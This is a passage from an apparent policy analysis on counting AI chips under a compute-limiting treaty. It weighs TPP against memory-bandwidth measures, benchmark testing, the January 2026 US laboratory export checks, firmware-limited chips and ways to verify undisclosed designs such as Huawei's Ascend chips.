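The rule removes the H20's advantage in generating text, but it overcounts every chip whose memory is strong relative to its arithmetic. It overcounts the H20 most. For pre-training, an H20 is worth about 0.15 H100s, an eighth of its count under the rule. Thirteen H20s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need more than 16 years to perform 10^24 operations, compared with two years for 16 H100s.

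The H200 does no more arithmetic than the H100, so its count is 43% too high for most pre-training. It is too high even for inference if Amazon's figure of a 9% throughput gain is right. The L20's count is also about twice what its arithmetic justifies, and the MI325X's is about a third too high.

The B300's count does not change, so it is still too high for 8-bit training and far too low for running AI agents. Taking the larger of two measures cannot correct for anything that neither measure includes, such as the links between chips in a rack.

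Overcounting is still the safer error, but it would not affect both sides equally. China's H20s would count for eight times as much as they do by TPP, while H100s would count the same as before.

A weighted average would soften this. With equal weights for TPP and memory bandwidth, an H20 counts as 0.67, so 23 fit within the limit. A count of 0.67 is more than four times the H20's value for pre-training and a little over half its value for generating text in small batches. The right weights depend on how developers divide their time between these kinds of work, which has shifted towards inference as reinforcement learning has grown. Multiplying the two measures would be worse, because a designer could push the score towards zero by cutting either one.

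### Two totals instead of one

Counting each chip by its strongest measure also makes the total hard to interpret, because the total may not match the cluster's combined performance on any measure. For example, two B300s in the GB300 version and seven H20s would together count as 15.9 H100s, but they have the combined TPP of 8.6 H100s and the combined memory bandwidth of 13.

The parties could avoid this by keeping two totals and covering a cluster if either exceeds the total for 16 H100s (253,440 TPP or 53.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth). For a cluster of identical chips, this gives the same result as the strongest-measure rule, so an owner could still keep 13 H20s or 62 L20s. For a mixed cluster, inspectors could still work out training time from the TPP total and estimate from the bandwidth total how fast the cluster could generate text.

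MIRI's revised draft already works much like this, with the amount of high-bandwidth memory as its second limit. A limit on memory bandwidth would also cover chips with graphics memory, such as the L20, but it would still miss chips that hold a model in on-chip memory.

### What extra measures cost

Each additional limit brings in products that have little to do with AI, such as network switches. A switch chip with sixteen 400-gigabit ports does very little arithmetic, but it moves 1,600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, which is above the bills' interconnect limit of 1,100. The AI OVERWATCH Act's exemption for products outside data centres would not exclude such switches, since companies sell them for data centres. The bill would cover them only if officials regarded the chip as a "digital processing unit". The October 2022 rule avoided this problem by also requiring a high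 processing score.

Drafters can reduce the problem with a low floor on TPP, below which the bandwidth limits do not apply. The floor would be another cut-off, but if it were low enough, chips below it would be of little use even for inference.

More limits also mean more to negotiate. The AI OVERWATCH Act uses eight numbers to define a covered chip, not including its definition of the restricted class. The United States and China would each know which numbers favoured their own chips, and could use their vetoes to keep those numbers.

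The parties must also agree on how to combine the measures. In his letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar proposed that officials compare US chips with China's best on TPP, density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, using yearly intelligence assessments. He did not specify how to treat a chip that was much better on one measure and worse on the other three. The H20 was designed with this kind of imbalance, so the treatment of such cases would decide whether chips like it could be sold.

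### Measuring speed on a standard workload

The parties could set aside these formulas and time each chip design on a standard job, such as part of a training run followed by a fixed amount of text generation. A chip that finished in half an H100's time would count as two H100s. The result would reflect memory, links and every other feature that affects the job, without measuring each one separately.

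The strongest objection to counting chips by benchmark score is that a state would want low scores, because they would let it hold more chips. Chip makers tune their software for months before they publish benchmark results, because high scores help sales. A state could instead submit slow software for the test and use better software afterwards, without changing the hardware. Slow software would not affect a count based on the chips' theoretical peak performance.

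Having the other side write the software would only partly help. Its engineers would need detailed knowledge of the chip, which the designer would probably want to keep secret, and their first versions might run slowly too. A measured speed therefore shows only that a chip is at least that fast.

Negotiators would also argue over the choice of workload, as they would over weights. Under the roofline rule, an H20 generating short texts counts as 1.19 H100s when serving 16 users at once but 0.15 when serving 300. Changing the test from 16 users to 300 would raise the number of H20s allowed outside a declared facility from 13 to 107. Testing each chip at several settings and taking its highest score would prevent this, but it would overcount specialised chips just as the strongest-measure rule does.

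Measured speeds would be most reliable for chips that are already in wide use, such as the H100 and the H20. Independent developers have tuned software for both, and either government could test its own samples. The results could help the parties agree on a fixed count for each of these designs in the treaty's annex.

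## Checking a declared figure

If a treaty's annex gives every chip design a fixed count, someone has to check that each count is right and that the chips in a building are of the declared design. Specialists can check each design's count once, in a laboratory, over several months. An inspector may have only a few hours to check thousands of chips, so the on-site test has to be simple.

### Evidence for each unit

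| Unit | What the parties need to know about the design | Check on a sample | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP and H100-equivalents | number of arithmetic units, operations per clock cycle, highest clock speed | time large matrix multiplications | shows only that the chip is at least that fast |
| Performance density | TPP, plus the area and transistor type of every logic die | open the package and measure the dies | usually destroys the chip |
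| Memory bandwidth | number, type and speed of memory stacks or chips | count the stacks and time large transfers | similar stacks can run at different speeds |
| Interconnect bandwidth | number and rated speed of links | inspect the ports and time transfers | can miss links that the owner has switched off |

For a chip on open sale, the parties can start from the manufacturer's datasheet and test samples to confirm it. On site, an inspector would mainly compare model and serial numbers with the register, which has to name the exact version of each design. For example, Nvidia sells the H100 as a plug-in card as well as in a server version. *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, lists the card's published speed as 756 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of about 12,100, almost a quarter less than the server version's, so an owner who declared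 server versions as cards would hide that share of their capacity.

The reliability of a serial number depends on the record behind it. Monitors could record the serial numbers of new chips at the factory, but for older chips an inspector would depend on the manufacturer's records. Someone could also copy a label onto a different chip. To deter this, inspectors could open a few chips chosen at random and check the dies, whose size and layout are hard to fake.

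Counting memory stacks gives a rough figure for bandwidth. The H100's five stacks provide about 0.67 terabytes per second each, while the H200's six provide 0.8 each. An inspector who counted the H200's stacks but assumed the H100's speed per stack would get 4.0 terabytes per second, about a sixth too low.

### The US laboratory tests

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China includes a testing scheme that treaty drafters could adapt. In the licence application, the exporter must state the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the amount of DRAM in its package and its power consumption at maximum TPP. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip model's specifications since its launch or an earlier shipment.

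An independent laboratory must review each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may choose and test a representative sample. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and to do the tests there. No company from China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo may control the laboratory, and the laboratory may not have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The exporter then loses access to the easier licence review until it chooses another laboratory.

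The laboratory must confirm that the TPP, the two bandwidths and the memory capacity are "at or below" the declared values, but it does not have to confirm the power figure. When it announced the rule, BIS said the tests would verify "performance and security", but none of the four figures the laboratory must confirm concerns security.

The rule does not set a sample size. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment were faster than declared, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If 10% were faster, a sample of 29 would give the same chance. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the shipment, so inspectors can find substituted chips by testing relatively few, provided the test can recognise them.

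The words "at or below" make that difficult, because a speed test gives only a minimum for a chip's TPP. This hardly matters for the H200, because Nvidia has published its specifications, many independent developers have used it, and its TPP and memory bandwidth are both about a quarter below the rule's limits. AMD's MI325X is a harder case because its TPP is less than 1% below the limit, and speed tests are nowhere near that accurate. A laboratory would need details of the chip's design to certify its TPP.

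*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that testing the chips in the United States also allows the government to apply the 25% tariff to them.

Little is public about how the scheme has worked. In July, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, had told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent.

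The problems reported so far concern licences and buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* described approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. The bureau does not appear to have published any laboratory results, so it is unclear whether the tests have ever stopped a shipment.

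A treaty would need to change who does the testing, because neither China nor the United States would accept a rule that only the other's laboratories could do it. Each side could test samples of the other's chips in its own laboratory, or the two could run a joint laboratory.

### Theoretical peak and measured speed

Real programs always fall short of a chip's theoretical peak, even at multiplying large matrices, the task that suits AI chips best:

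| Chip | Number format | Share of theoretical peak reached |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 16-bit | 88% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, one of its two dies | 16-bit | 86% |
| Huawei Ascend 910 die in a CloudMatrix384 system | 8-bit | 77–83% |
| Nvidia H100 | 64-bit | 47% or 85%, depending on the program |
| Nvidia B300 | 4-bit | under 33% or about 50%, depending on the software library |

Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the 16-bit results in *Ascend to Science*. They measured 324 trillion operations a second on a 910C die with a peak of 378.9 trillion. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the 8-bit result.

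*Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) compared two programs on the H100 that moved the same amount of data to and from memory, and one came almost twice as close to the peak as the other. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) tested the B300 and had to derive its 4-bit peak from Nvidia's figure for a whole rack. Nvidia rates the chip about 10% lower in eight-chip servers, so the true share of the peak reached in the test may be slightly higher.

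A test that uses the manufacturer's software may understate how fast a chip can run. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) describes new code that outperformed Nvidia's standard library by almost 7% on one version of the H100. It also reports that a B200 can draw extra power for the first few hundred milliseconds of full load, so a very short test can overstate its sustained speed.

Measured speed also depends on the server and the task. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), switching to 8-bit numbers made B300s generate text 19% faster in one server and 7% faster in another. The older B200 beat the B300 by 16% in one test with a small language model, although the B300's TPP is 50% higher. Xue and colleagues measured at most 1.5 trillion operations a second when Huawei's chips multiplied a matrix by a single column of numbers, a task that depends on memory bandwidth.

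Careful testing reduces random error but takes a lot of work. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) ran each benchmark 50 times on each of 16 chips, then repeated the set at every power limit it studied.

A treaty might therefore prefer the theoretical peak. Both sides can calculate it from the same design details, and a state cannot lower it by writing slow software. Both countries already use peak figures in official counts. The United States uses TPP, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese statistical standards that rely on theoretical speed on 32-bit numbers.

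Li and colleagues, who work for a Shanghai company, want to replace such figures with measurements of the computing a machine can deliver. Their proposal is for a market in which owners are paid for their capacity and so have a reason to overstate it. A test can expose overstatement, because no machine can run faster than its hardware allows. Under a treaty, owners would instead have a reason to understate their capacity, which a test cannot expose because a machine can be made to run slower. The company's calibrated values also differ from those it projects from datasheets, by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% in the opposite direction for the Ascend 910B. Two governments that calibrated chips differently could easily disagree by as much.

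Peak figures overcount some chips more than others. Using the best measured speeds in the table instead would cut the 910C's count by about 14% and the B300's by about half. The United States could fairly complain that peak figures favour China, although part of the gap may close as developers improve their 4-bit software.

### Limits in hardware and in software

A chip may be slow because its designer left out arithmetic units or because the manufacturer permanently disconnected some of them. It may also have working units held back by firmware (the device's built-in control software) or by a power limit that the owner can change. A speed test gives the same result in all these cases, but a chip held back by firmware or a power limit could later become faster without new silicon.

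The parties would have to decide whether to count a chip by its present or its potential performance. Nvidia's RTX 5090D gaming card, for example, seems to keep most of the hardware of the faster RTX 5090. Under the MIRI draft, an owner could keep 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility, which is 53 of these cards at their TPP of about 4,750. If the cards could run at the RTX 5090's TPP of about 6,700, the same 53 would count as 22 H100-equivalents.

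US rules have used both approaches. The October 2022 rule covered chips that someone could reprogram to exceed its limit on transfer rate, while the laboratory tests of January 2026 apply to chips as the exporter presents them. The MIRI draft is unclear on this point. Scher and colleagues include hardware that owners could repurpose for AI. They add up each chip's TPP as its "effective computing capacity", but do not say whether this includes performance that the manufacturer has disabled.

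The main argument for counting potential performance is that a state could otherwise fill its facilities with slowed chips, pass every inspection, and speed them all up the day it left the treaty, sharply increasing its capacity without any new chips.

Counting every circuit on a die would overstate the performance of some chips. The RTX 4090 uses 16,384 of its die's 18,432 cores. Counting all of them would raise its TPP from 5,286 to about 5,950, but some of the unused cores probably have manufacturing defects and will never work.

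A reasonable compromise would be to count a chip's potential performance unless the manufacturer can show both sides that a reduction is permanent, meaning that even the manufacturer cannot reverse it. A power limit set by the owner would never lower a chip's count. This rule would give chip makers a reason to remove circuits or permanently disconnect them at the factory, where monitors could check the work.

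### Chips without public datasheets

Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres. They have less need than Nvidia to publish full specifications, and a foreign government may be unable to buy a sample. Outsiders already have to estimate some specifications, as Epoch AI did for Google's TPU v7.

Huawei has not published chip-level specifications for the Ascend 910B, according to Li and colleagues. Researchers who use the chip give different peaks for 16-bit numbers:

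- Xue and colleagues give 294.9 trillion operations a second for a version with 20 cores, which is a TPP of 4,718. *AscendFHE* derived almost the same figure from Huawei's software for a version called the 910B3.
- *AscSpMM* (2026) gives 313 trillion for the 910B3, a TPP of 5,008.
- *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 trillion for a version with 24 cores, a TPP of 6,016.

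An owner could keep 53, 50 or 42 of these chips outside a declared facility, depending on which figure is used. The lowest TPP is just under the US cut-off of 4,800, and the other two are above it. If the 910B3 has 20 cores, the two higher figures both imply about 15.7 trillion operations a second per core, compared with 14.7 trillion for the lowest. The sources may therefore agree about the cores but use different clock speeds. An inspector who knew the number of cores and the highest clock speed of each version could probably determine the correct figure.

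Figures for newer chips are even harder to check. To estimate China's chip production in 2026, CNAS had to assume, based on early press reports, that Huawei's 910D would have about the same TPP as the H100.

For an unpublished design, a party would have to disclose at least:

- the number of arithmetic units, their operations per clock cycle in each number format, and the highest clock speed;
- the area and transistor type of each logic die;
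- the type, amount and bandwidth of memory, including on-chip memory that can hold a model's weights;
- the number and speed of links to other chips;
- the highest power consumption; and
- any disabled circuits, and who could enable them.

It would also have to supply working samples, with the software needed to test them.

Inspectors could compare these answers with one another, and performance density is useful for this. The H20's die is about the same size as the H100's, but its performance density is 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. If a state declared an unknown chip with figures like the H20's, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the rest of the silicon was for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an older manufacturing process or a large amount of on-chip memory, but the state would have to provide evidence for it.

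Companies will want to keep some of these details secret. The treaty's technical body could hold the full file and give inspectors only the agreed count and a way to recognise the chip. If a party refused to show a design even to the technical body, the body could measure the die and assume a high performance density. At the H100's density, an undisclosed die of 800 square millimetres would have a TPP of 15,520 and count as almost one H100. The body would have to raise the assumed density as chip manufacturing improved, or states with the newest chips would gain by keeping their specifications secret.
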